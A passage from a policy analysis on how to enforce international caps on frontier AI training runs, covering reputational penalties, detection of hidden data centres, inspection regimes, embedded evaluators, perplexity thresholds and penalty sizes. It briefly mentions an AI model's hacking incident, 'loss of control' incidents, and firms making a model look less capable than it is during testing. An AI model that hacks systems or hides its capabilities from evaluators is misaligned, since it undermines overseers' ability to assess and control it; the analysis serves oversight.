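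In the fraud cases, the remaining 24.5% of the loss came from investors correcting their inflated valuation of the firm. Lost reputation therefore cost the average firm about a quarter of its market value, and legal penalties about 3%. For each dollar of inflated value, a firm lost that dollar plus another $3.08, of which $2.71 was lost reputation. The reputation figure is what remains after subtracting the other categories, so it may include the effect of other bad news, such as doubts about the managers' competence. But the estimate would have to be badly wrong for legal penalties to exceed lost reputation.

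Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) reproduced the environmental result in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, then repeated the analysis with newer data. In the newer data, share prices fell by less, and the average reputational penalty was still insignificant.

The most likely explanation for the contrast is that fraud harms investors and others who deal with the firm, while pollution mostly harms people who live nearby. Those harmed by fraud can protect themselves by demanding better terms or taking their business elsewhere, but the neighbors have no business to withdraw. The firm's partners may disapprove of the pollution but still have no reason to expect worse treatment themselves.

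A forbidden training run looks more like pollution. It endangers the public and puts rivals that kept their promises at an unfair disadvantage, while the firm's customers get a better model and its shareholders may own a more valuable company. The comparison isn't exact, since a catastrophic model would harm customers and shareholders too, but each of them might reasonably think that leaving the firm on their own wouldn't prevent it.

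Lying about a prohibited training run is closer to fraud than the run itself. To hide the run, a developer would probably have to falsify records and mislead inspectors, and a bank that used the developer's models might then wonder what else the developer had misreported. An agreement could strengthen this reaction by requiring member firms to repeat their compliance statements in investor reports and in contracts with large customers. A firm that broke the cap while claiming to comply would then have deceived the investors and customers whose money it needs.

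### What happened when firms missed their climate targets

The closest large test of companies' public promises concerns emissions. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 firms that had set targets for 2020.

| Outcome | Number of firms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 60.8% |
| Missed it | 88 | 8.5% |
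| Never disclosed the outcome | 320 | 30.7% |

Some firms in the last group may have replaced their targets with more ambitious ones. Others probably dropped them because they were going to fail. Jiang and colleagues could calculate the result for some of these firms from the firms' own emissions data, and 63% of those would have missed their targets. Finnair, Finland's national airline, was one of the firms whose targets vanished. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), the airline's financial statements for 2020 did not mention its target for that year, but it had set new ones for 2025 and 2045.

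The failures drew little attention. Jiang and colleagues found press coverage of only three of the 88 firms that missed their targets, all of which had admitted it in their own sustainability reports, and no coverage of the disappearances. Firms that missed their targets saw no significant fall in share price compared with the market, and no significant change in media sentiment, environmental ratings or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. Announcing the targets had improved firms' media sentiment and ratings, so on average they benefited from the promise and suffered no measurable loss when they broke it. This may help explain why targets remain popular. *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026) reports that 84% of the large American firms in the S&P 500 index disclosed one in 2025.

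Two exceptions suggest that publicity matters. Headlines reported the failures of both FedEx and Kraft Heinz. From the day before the article to ten days after it, their shares fell by about 4% and 6% relative to the market, and both faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two companies are weak evidence, since other news could have moved their shares. But if publicity caused the falls, investors penalized firms that admitted their failures but not those that kept quiet.

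A forbidden training run would attract far more attention than a missed emissions target, because reporters closely watch the few frontier developers. The study is a better guide to how a developer might quietly abandon a promise, by replacing an awkward limit with a new commitment shortly before the old one fell due. Yearly compliance statements would make this harder, especially if an outside body had to publish the result whenever a firm failed to. International lawyers usually expect formal dispute settlement to help in the same way. Brewster (2013) explains the conventional view that a tribunal raises the reputational cost of a breach by ruling authoritatively that one occurred and making the ruling public.

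### What trust is worth during a race

Suppose others will stop trusting a firm if they catch it breaking a promise. The firm's decision then depends on how much that trust would have earned it. Let v be the value of being trusted for a year, and δ the discount factor. The value of trust from next year onwards is

δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv / (1 − δ)

This sum replaces L, so the firm complies if q times the sum exceeds C, its one-off gain from breaching.

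With invented figures of v = $1 billion and δ = 0.9, trust is worth $9 billion. But suppose there is a 30% chance each year that the race ends and trust stops mattering, perhaps because one developer has become so powerful that nobody can refuse to deal with it. A dollar of next year's benefit is then worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 today, and trust is worth only about $1.7 billion. It is worth even less if others forgive a breach quickly.

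| Assumption | Value of trust | Expected loss if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust matters indefinitely, and a breach destroys it for good | $9.0bn | $4.5bn |
| Others forgive a breach after three years | $2.4bn | $1.2bn |
| The race has a 30% chance of ending each year | $1.7bn | $0.9bn |
| The race may end, and others forgive after three years | $1.3bn | $0.6bn |

The racing firm in the earlier example would gain $6 billion by breaching. It would comply if trust mattered indefinitely and detection were certain. But with a 30% yearly chance that the race ends, it would breach even if it were sure to be caught. The cautious firm, which would gain only $500 million, would still comply if the chance of detection were at least about 30%.

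The same calculation applies to a government with a short horizon. If trust is worth $1 billion a year to a state but its leaders count only the next two years, they too value it at about $1.7 billion.

The end of the race might instead make trust more valuable. For example, a government choosing one developer to lead a joint project would probably want one that had kept its word. But compliance depends on what the firm's own managers believe, and those who expect AI to transform the world within a few years have the least reason to protect a reputation for the decades after. The formula also treats the gain from a breach as a one-time gain. A run that put a firm permanently ahead would bring gains every year, so C could grow along with the stakes.

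### Who would react to an AI firm's breach

The billion dollars a year in the example would have to come from particular people, and they care about different things.

**Recruits and staff** are the audience most likely to punish harm to outsiders, because some chose their employer partly for its attitude to safety and can easily find other work. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that when people join the company because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He says customers or the media sometimes have a similar effect. He is describing his own company's influence and gives no figures. Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, worries that candidates may mention a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false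 impression of how much recruits care about it.

Even if Amodei is right, he is describing a reward for a practice that everyone can see. It doesn't follow that recruits would punish a hidden breach. Employees who own shares might lose money by exposing a breach. And if AI systems take over more of the research, developers will have less reason to fear losing recruits.

**Business customers** care most about whether a model is good, reliable and secure. They might leave a developer that had lied about its security, but a training run larger than agreed does them no obvious harm. Switching would also be expensive for customers who had built products around the model.

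Investors have a strong reason to react to a breach if they expect fines, lost chips or lost contracts. The environmental studies suggest that they would otherwise react little, and a run that produced a better model might raise the firm's share price.

The incidents of 2026 are only weak evidence of how investors would react to a breach. Anthropic's record IPO came four months after it disclosed Claude's hacking, so the disclosure didn't frighten investors away, though nobody knows how much more they would have paid without it. The case is also a poor test of a broken promise, because the hacking was an accident that the company reported itself. Investors may be less forgiving of a forbidden training run that managers ordered and concealed.

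Regulators deal with the same few developers repeatedly, so a firm that deceived them could expect closer inspections and less benefit of the doubt. This gives the firm a reason to keep its word even when the fine is small, but a weaker one if the regulator's own government wants the firm to win the AI race.

**Rivals** would respond quickly, but mostly by retaliating, which Downs and Jones distinguish from reputational damage. If rivals learn of a forbidden run and start large runs of their own, they are retaliating, whatever they think of the firm's character. The prospect of retaliation could deter a breach, because a firm gains less from a forbidden run if its rivals immediately follow. But retaliating would also end the agreement.

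### How firms and states differ

A company can sometimes escape a bad reputation in ways that a state can't. After a 1996 crash killed all 110 people aboard one of its planes, the American budget airline ValuJet bought the parent of a smaller airline, AirTran, in 1997 and took AirTran's name. A frontier developer is too well known for a new name to help, but its owners could move the chips, staff and models to a company that had made no promise. A state's closest equivalent is a change of government, which may persuade others to forgive a breach but leaves the treaty in force.

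| | AI firm | State |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Recruits, staff, customers, investors, regulators and rivals, many of whom lose nothing directly from a forbidden run | Other governments, foreign investors and voters, who often judge trade, debt and security promises separately |
| Time horizon | Short if managers expect the race to end soon; longer if they hold shares and expect the firm to last | The state lasts, but its leaders may look no further than the next election |
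| Visibility of a breach | Low unless an inspector, employee or supplier reveals the run | Varies: creditors notice a missed debt payment at once, but a secret weapons programme can stay hidden for years |
| Ability to rename, merge or dissolve | High, unless the agreement also binds parents, affiliates and successors | Very low, though a new government can disown its predecessor's conduct |

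## Check whether a firm's training runs can be observed

A firm that breaks a cap faces no reputational or legal penalty until someone discovers the violation and acts on it. Let q be the chance that someone notices the run, the evidence reaches a body with power over the firm, and that body acts. Suppose inspectors notice 90% of forbidden runs, the home state shares 60% of their findings, and other governments act on half of what they receive. Then q is 27%. Perfect detection would raise it only to 30%, whereas a rule that findings go straight to every member would raise it to 45%.

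### What makes a firm easier to watch than a state

A company has fewer ways to hide a training project than a country, which can close its airspace, turn inspectors away and order its officials to keep quiet. A company controls no territory, so police with a warrant can enter its buildings and a court can order it to hand over records. The order doesn't have to come from the national government. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". American courts generally let a plaintiff demand internal documents, so California might learn things about a developer that the federal government preferred not to ask about.

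A company's chip and power suppliers also have records of its purchases. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to their owners, but the facilities it has identified house only 15% of the total. Outsiders therefore know much more about who owns the chips than about where they are, which is useful for an agreement that binds firms. If a developer had bought 400,000 chips and its declared sites held 310,000, it would have to explain the other 90,000.

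Staff could also expose a forbidden run. If 200 people knew about it and each had an independent 2% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one would do so would be 98%. With 50 people it would be 64%, and with ten it would be 18%. Developers that hand more of their research to AI systems will need fewer people to know about a run, so exposure by staff may become less likely.

A firm's best chance of hiding a training run lies with its own government, which controls the police and the reach of the courts and may not want to find anything. Foreign intelligence services can look without permission, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that third parties would struggle to verify what those services found. The paper also notes that a refusal to cooperate could count as a violation in itself, and that inspectors could presume it hides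 a worse one, as in nuclear non-proliferation. An agreement on training runs should say so explicitly. A home state that blocked an inspection would then have to defend its refusal instead of waiting for others to prove what happened inside the data centre.

### The arithmetic of size

The time a training run takes is

total FLOP / (number of chips × rated speed of each chip × utilisation)

where utilisation is the share of the rated speed that the chips achieve in practice. An H100-class chip is rated at about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, so a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days. On 1,000 chips the same run takes about 40 years. No firm in a race can wait that long, so it needs a very large cluster, and a cluster of 100,000 H100s draws around 100 megawatts.

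Buildings on that scale are hard to disguise. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. In the test they rely on, software analysing satellite images recognised every data centre above that size but missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also warn that an owner who actively conceals a site might be able to hide even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

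### Why size protects less each year

Koopmanschap and Barten define the "enforcement breaking point" of a policy as the compute threshold at which the policy stops working. They divide enforcement into three tasks:

- stopping violations on chips that inspectors already monitor;
- making sure that new chips go only to monitored sites;
- finding existing chips that nobody has declared.

The first two tasks remain fairly workable as thresholds fall. Inspectors can cut the power to a monitored site, and governments can track new advanced chips from the factory because only a few companies make the parts. Finding undeclared chips fails first, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings and there are many more buildings to check.

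How soon that happens depends on algorithms. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, the time needed to match a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run falls quickly:

| H100-class chips | At signing | Two years later | Four years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 145 days | 16 days | 2 days |
| 10,000 | 4 years | 161 days | 18 days |
| 1,000 | 40 years | 4.4 years | 179 days |

After two years, a firm could match the original run in under six months at a site close to the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect. After four years, it could do so at a site far smaller than that. Lowering the FLOP limit keeps the rule up to date but doesn't make the smaller site easier to detect. Registering the chips at the start, while the clusters are still large, would help more.

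The factor of three may also be too low for the next few years. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic's research for eleven weeks and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration there. METR called that figure substantially uncertain. But AI systems can search for better algorithms through thousands of small experiments, none of which would break a cap.

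Models can also become more capable after pretraining. Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's programming and mathematics, and a finished model often does better when it can spend more computation on each answer. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, accept that governments may eventually have to monitor both. They also expect a firm or state trying to evade a ban to spread its training over many sites, so inspectors might have to watch fairly small data centres. MIRI's draft agreement limits further training of an existing model to 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of its limit for training a new one.

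### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check what a developer does with its chips. They call these methods layers because each could eventually provide substantial evidence by itself, so anyone cheating would have to defeat several at once.

| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Record traces of what each chip does, for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
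| Taps on the network between chips | Compare the data passing between chips with the work the firm declared | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors such as power meters | Estimate the total computation, so that inspectors can see whether declared work accounts for it | Needs secure computers, trusted by both sides, to check the declared work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
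| Interviews with staff | Expose inconsistencies between accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Gather evidence without the firm's consent | Adversarial, and hard for others to verify |

If sensors, interviews and whistleblowers each had a 40% chance of catching a forbidden run, and their failures were independent, at least one would catch it 78% of the time. But a home government that wanted to protect the firm could obstruct all three, so their failures would not be independent.

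Baker and colleagues think governments could start using the last three layers with little preparation, but that cheats could probably get round the first three until much more research is done. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about doing without new technology if inspectors can visit. Inspectors could start now by counting the chips in a data centre and installing cameras to check that none leave. Both reports assume that the cheat is a determined state. The methods should work better against a company acting without its government's help.

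Inspectors also have to know what the counted chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of its work, inspectors verify the entries (partly by rerunning some of the work), and the firm shows that it has too few unexplained chip-hours for a violation. How well this works depends heavily on the cap. In 90 days, 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation perform about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If inspectors verified 85% of that, the remaining 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP would be less than a tenth of a 5 × 10^26 run, but 47 times the upper limit of 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft. To rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to account for all but 0.3% of the chips' time.

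For a low cap, preventing most of the chips from training at all would be more practical. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can move in and out of small groups of chips, so that each group can answer users' questions but the groups can't efficiently train a model together. This suits companies that use many of their chips to serve customers, and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code.

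### How inspectors enter private chemical plants

Private firms already accept international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997. Many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Phosgene, used as a poison gas in the First World War, is also a raw material for plastics, so the convention had to cover commercial factories as well as arsenals. Only states are parties to the convention, and each passes laws requiring its companies to cooperate.

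A plant that handles listed chemicals above set quantities must declare its activities to a national authority, which passes the figures to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW routinely inspects plants to check the declarations. It gives 48 hours' notice for plants that handle the more sensitive industrial chemicals and 120 hours for most others. A frontier developer could similarly declare every cluster above a set size and every planned run, and be inspected routinely even when no one suspects a violation.

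Routine visits can't find a plant that nobody has declared. The convention therefore lets any member state demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The inspected state has no right to refuse, although the US law implementing the convention lets the president do so on national security grounds. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop an abusive request, but only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a mistaken accusation would embarrass the accuser and invite retaliation. An AI agreement could reduce that political risk by letting its technical body order such inspections itself, for example when a firm's chip purchases didn't match its declared sites.

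The Chemical Weapons Convention protects trade secrets through "managed access". During a challenge inspection, the state can cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and let inspectors choose rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. OPCW staff also have a duty of confidentiality. At a data centre, inspectors could check the number of chips and the total computation without reading the code or copying the model.

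The timetable for chemical weapons inspections would need to change for training runs. The state can take up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country to let them inside the site. Chemicals leave residues that inspectors may still find after that delay, but a firm can stop a training run in seconds. Cameras and sealed logs installed beforehand would therefore matter more than a quick visit.

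### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised evaluators employee-like access, a form of inspection that needs no treaty. In his September essay, Amodei said the evaluators would verify safety practices and commitments, report incidents and assess training processes as well as finished models. He called this the key step in making promises to slow down verifiable. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match this access the same day as Amodei's essay.

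Amodei cited banking as a precedent. Government examiners work on the premises of the largest American banks all year, because a bank knows its own risks far better than anyone outside. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic admits the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that bank examiners have the legal power to see the books and question officers under oath, and the bank can't dismiss them. Even so, examination doesn't ensure that problems get fixed. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

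Gyges doubts that METR, Anthropic's main evaluator, could do the job. He argues that METR is too small, that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) partly addressed the first two objections by requiring evaluators to hold no equity in the company and by adding SecureBio and Accenture, but it did not address Anthropic's ability to revoke their authority.

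Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access similar to that of its own risk teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Other evaluators start with much less, and SecureBio needs approval to publish. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.

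| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices in general | Agreed questions; METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Internal Slack messages, and some information that OpenAI withholds for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons |
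| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo can talk freely only to people OpenAI has approved, but can ask to add others |
| Publishing | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | Apollo publishes its own conclusions; OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

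Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but concludes that the terms do not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as part of its duties under the White House Accord, without mentioning that commitment. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

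For a training-run agreement, the narrow scope is a bigger problem than the missing Slack messages, because an assessor who studies one run chosen by the company can't tell whether there was another. METR's access at Anthropic is more promising because its eleven-week study included data on training compute, according to Bot Mutiny. However, Anthropic treats compute and training information as commercially sensitive, and METR's published report lacked some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

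Checking a compute cap should require less disclosure than METR's study of research speed did. The evaluator could keep every figure secret and publish only whether any run had exceeded the limit. The contract should bar the firm from redacting that statement, give the evaluator a complete list of clusters and runs, and let the evaluator report directly to the international body. It should also prohibit the firm from dismissing the evaluator without that body's consent.

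### Perplexity as a shared measure

OpenAI has proposed setting thresholds by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If it always gives the correct token a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. In general,

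perplexity = 2^(b/n)

where n is the number of tokens and b is the sum of −log₂(p) over the probabilities p that the model gave to the correct tokens. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

A perplexity threshold is attractive because perplexity measures the result of training. If a firm finds an algorithm that produces the same model with a third of the computation, the run counts for only a third as much against a FLOP cap, but the model's perplexity is the same. The threshold therefore wouldn't need lowering every year as algorithms improve. Developers can also forecast perplexity fairly well from smaller runs, so they would usually know whether a planned run was likely to cross the threshold.

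But the parties would first have to agree on how to calculate perplexity. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each needing 400 bits to encode it, but one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. Because perplexity is calculated per token, their scores would be about 3 and 4. Measuring bits per character instead would remove this difference. The parties would also need test passages that the models haven't seen in training, since a model predicts familiar text unusually well. An outside body should therefore hold the passages and keep them secret.

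In November, OpenAI released data on its models' perplexity over time, which Mowshowitz calls "an excellent sign". Outsiders can see the trend that OpenAI reports, but to check the figures they would need access to the models, including unreleased ones, and to the probabilities those models assign to text. OpenAI's terms for METR mention sampling, which means collecting a model's outputs and may not include the probabilities.

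Evaluators would also have to know they were testing the right model, because a firm under a cap would want its model to look less capable than it was. Firms usually have the opposite incentive on benchmarks. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test in a secure part of the hardware that accepts only code both sides have approved, and checking that the model there is the one the firm trained. They doubt that existing chips are secure enough to resist a well-resourced state, though a company would find them harder to break.

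Even an accurate perplexity figure would miss much of what reinforcement learning adds, because a model can become far better at programming while its perplexity on ordinary text stays the same or gets worse. Evaluators should therefore measure perplexity at the end of pretraining, and the agreement would need a separate limit on the training that follows.

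## Set penalties larger than the gain from a breach

Treaties between states are a poor model for punishing a company because they contain few punishments. The usual remedy for a serious breach is reciprocity, which lets the wronged states stop meeting their own obligations. Under the Vienna Convention, the other members of a treaty with many members must normally agree unanimously before they suspend it. But any member may suspend the treaty for itself if one member's breach radically changes the position of all the rest, as in disarmament. A training-run agreement would probably qualify for this exception, but a government that used it would be letting its own developers start the large runs it joined the agreement to prevent.

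Collective sanctions are rare. The International Labour Organization dates from 1919, but in 2000 it called on its members for the first time to act against a state that had ignored its findings, over forced labour in Myanmar.

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, in *The New Sovereignty* (1995), thought this was no great loss because governments seldom break treaties on purpose. More often, they argued, the wording is ambiguous, the state lacks the money or officials to do what it promised, or the change takes longer than expected. They therefore wanted treaty bodies to manage non-compliance through reporting, consultation and technical help. For example, after the Soviet collapse, Russia could not stop making ozone-depleting chemicals by the Montreal Protocol's 1996 deadline. The other members agreed a later timetable and limited its exports, donors paid to close the factories, and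 production ended in 2000.

This treatment would suit some breaches by AI firms. A developer might miscount its fine-tuning or file its chip register late, and if an inspector treated it as a criminal, it would be less candid next time. But a developer that trains for five months in a hidden data centre has enough money, lawyers and engineers to comply, and breaks the rule because it gains by doing so.

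Governments also have tools against companies that they lack against each other. A regulator can fine a firm or withdraw its licence, and a court can order it to stop a run and jail managers who defy the order. Personal penalties matter because managers may not bear much of the company's loss. Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, an American chief executive who wilfully certifies false accounts faces up to 20 years in prison. Governments could set a similar penalty for executives who wilfully falsify a yearly statement of compliance with a training cap.

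Cutting off a firm's supplies can hurt it more than a fine. In 2017 the Chinese telecoms manufacturer ZTE pleaded guilty to shipping American technology to Iran and agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion. The US Commerce Department later found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the staff involved, and in April 2018 banned American companies from supplying the firm. ZTE relied on American chips, and within a month it had stopped its main operations.

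### The penalty rule

A firm complies if the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain from breaching:

qL ≥ C, so L ≥ C/q

If a forbidden run would earn a firm $6 billion and there is a 30% chance that others detect the run and act on it, the firm must stand to lose at least $20 billion if that happens. Lost contracts and damaged trust count toward that total along with any fine, but the reputational loss from a forbidden run may be small.

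The sum is smaller if the authorities also take away what the firm gained, for example by halting the run or placing the model in secure custody. The firm then enjoys the gain only if nobody acts, so it compares (1 − q)C with qL, and the rule becomes

L ≥ C(1 − q)/q

| q | Loss needed to deter a $6bn gain if the firm keeps the model | Loss needed if it forfeits the whole gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $60bn | $54bn |
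| 0.3 | $20bn | $14bn |
| 0.5 | $12bn | $6bn |
| 0.9 | $6.7bn | $0.7bn |

Forfeiture helps most when detection is already good. It also has to come early, because a firm that has used the model for a year has earned revenue and learned things that nobody can confiscate.

Many laws set fines as a percentage of turnover. For a developer with a turnover of $70 billion, a 3% fine is $2.1 billion. At q = 0.5, that deters a breach only if the gain is below about $1.05 billion. A smaller developer with a turnover of $2 billion would face a fine of $60 million, although it might gain more than the leader by catching up. Turnover measures what a firm has already sold, which may have little to do with what a forbidden run is worth to it. The drafter could instead tie the fine to the size of the run, so that a firm already over the cap would still have a reason not to go ten times over it.

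Raising L may also lower q. Suppose governments double the penalty from $20 billion to $40 billion, and regulators then become so reluctant to ruin a national champion that q falls from 0.3 to 0.1. The expected penalty falls from $6 billion to $4 billion.

### What existing laws could impose

Current laws in the European Union, California and New York show what penalties legislators have been willing to impose on AI developers. None of these laws makes it an offence to exceed an international training cap, because no such cap exists.

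| Law | Maximum fine | Gain that one fine deters at q = 0.5 | What it reaches before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for providers of general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | $1.05 billion, if turnover is $70 billion | A duty to notify the European Commission about models above 10^25 FLOP |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $500,000 | The firm's published safety framework and its assessments of risk from internal use |
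| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $500,000, then $1.5 million | A safety framework similar to California's |
| US federal law on deceiving consumers | Usually none for a first deception; about $53,000 for each violation of an earlier order | Depends on the number of violations | False statements, including those about training |

The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. A provider must notify it within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the threshold, which could be during training. The Commission can later restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn, but it cannot forbid the run. The Act covers models that a company puts on the European market, so a developer that kept a forbidden model in its own laboratory and used it only to design the next one might escape these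 rules altogether.

SB 53 comes closer to enforcing a promise. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. California's attorney general could therefore sue a firm that broke a compute cap it had written into its framework. But the firm could amend the framework if it published the change and its reasons, and the fine would be trivial. To deter a breach worth $6 billion at q = 0.5, the attorney general would have to prove 12,000 violations.

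The firm can also keep its stricter promises out of the legal document. Mowshowitz notes in thezvi that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own Responsible Scaling Policy. Illinois's SB 315 is a similar state law. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that a June draft of a federal law appears to borrow from all three states. For three years, that draft would also have overridden state laws specifically about developing AI models.

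Under federal deception law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices. Someone choosing a chatbot may not care how much computation went into it. The FTC has much more power under the law once a firm has accepted an order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019, about 9% of its 2018 revenue, after the FTC accused it of breaking a 2012 order on privacy.

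The US government can act faster through export controls. On the afternoon of 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that it did so late the same day. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority for the order plausible.

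That order applied to finished models. The government also did not publish it, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out. A similar order could severely punish a firm for breaking a cap, but a secret one would be a poor deterrent because firms can't avoid a penalty if they don't know what triggers it.

A licence to train would let the government intervene earlier, but the Trump administration has rejected one. Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* quotes a June order stating that it creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) nevertheless describes the federal framework that followed as a de facto licensing system. In mid-October the administration had not yet published the framework, so it was unclear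 which models it covered.

### Amodei's proposal to let authorities block training

The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in Congress in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. This power would be hard to use against a training run because the risk must be "imminent", and the model might not be dangerous until months later.

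In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill with a similar limit. *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) quotes Politico as reporting that the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

The proposal that Amodei published on 30 November goes further. Mynavi News sets out its five principles for companies at or near the frontier:

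- Developers assess the risks of a frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and they disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outsiders they license, test and audit the models. If a model poses an unacceptable risk, the authorities can block its release, its internal use or its training.
- Developers admit embedded evaluators.
- Developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and an agency can extend the wait.
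- The authorities can block the training or deployment of a model that reaches a set level of capability without matching safeguards.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, thinks the two blocking powers together come close to requiring a licence to train, and notes that using them would not require an imminent risk. He also reports that Amodei considered limiting the computation that firms spend on capabilities research but now prefers capability thresholds, because they reward developers for making models safer. Under such thresholds, a firm could regain permission to train by improving its safeguards. This would lower its compliance cost, so a smaller penalty would be enough to make it comply.

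*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes Amodei's proposal for a federal law that would set a minimum and let states go further. Companies that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. The proposal is for national legislation, not a treaty, but a government needs powers like these to keep a promise to other governments that it will stop a training run.

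David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, had already objected in August to approving models before release. He predicted that developers would wait in a queue while China overtook them, and that the regulator would end up serving the largest companies, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that the plan has nobody to check the regulator, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A statute could address some of these objections by giving the agency a deadline for each decision and letting firms appeal to a court, and Amodei does ask for a defined administrative process. But a deadline would not stop Chinese developers from continuing their work, which is the main reason to want the same power in an international agreement.

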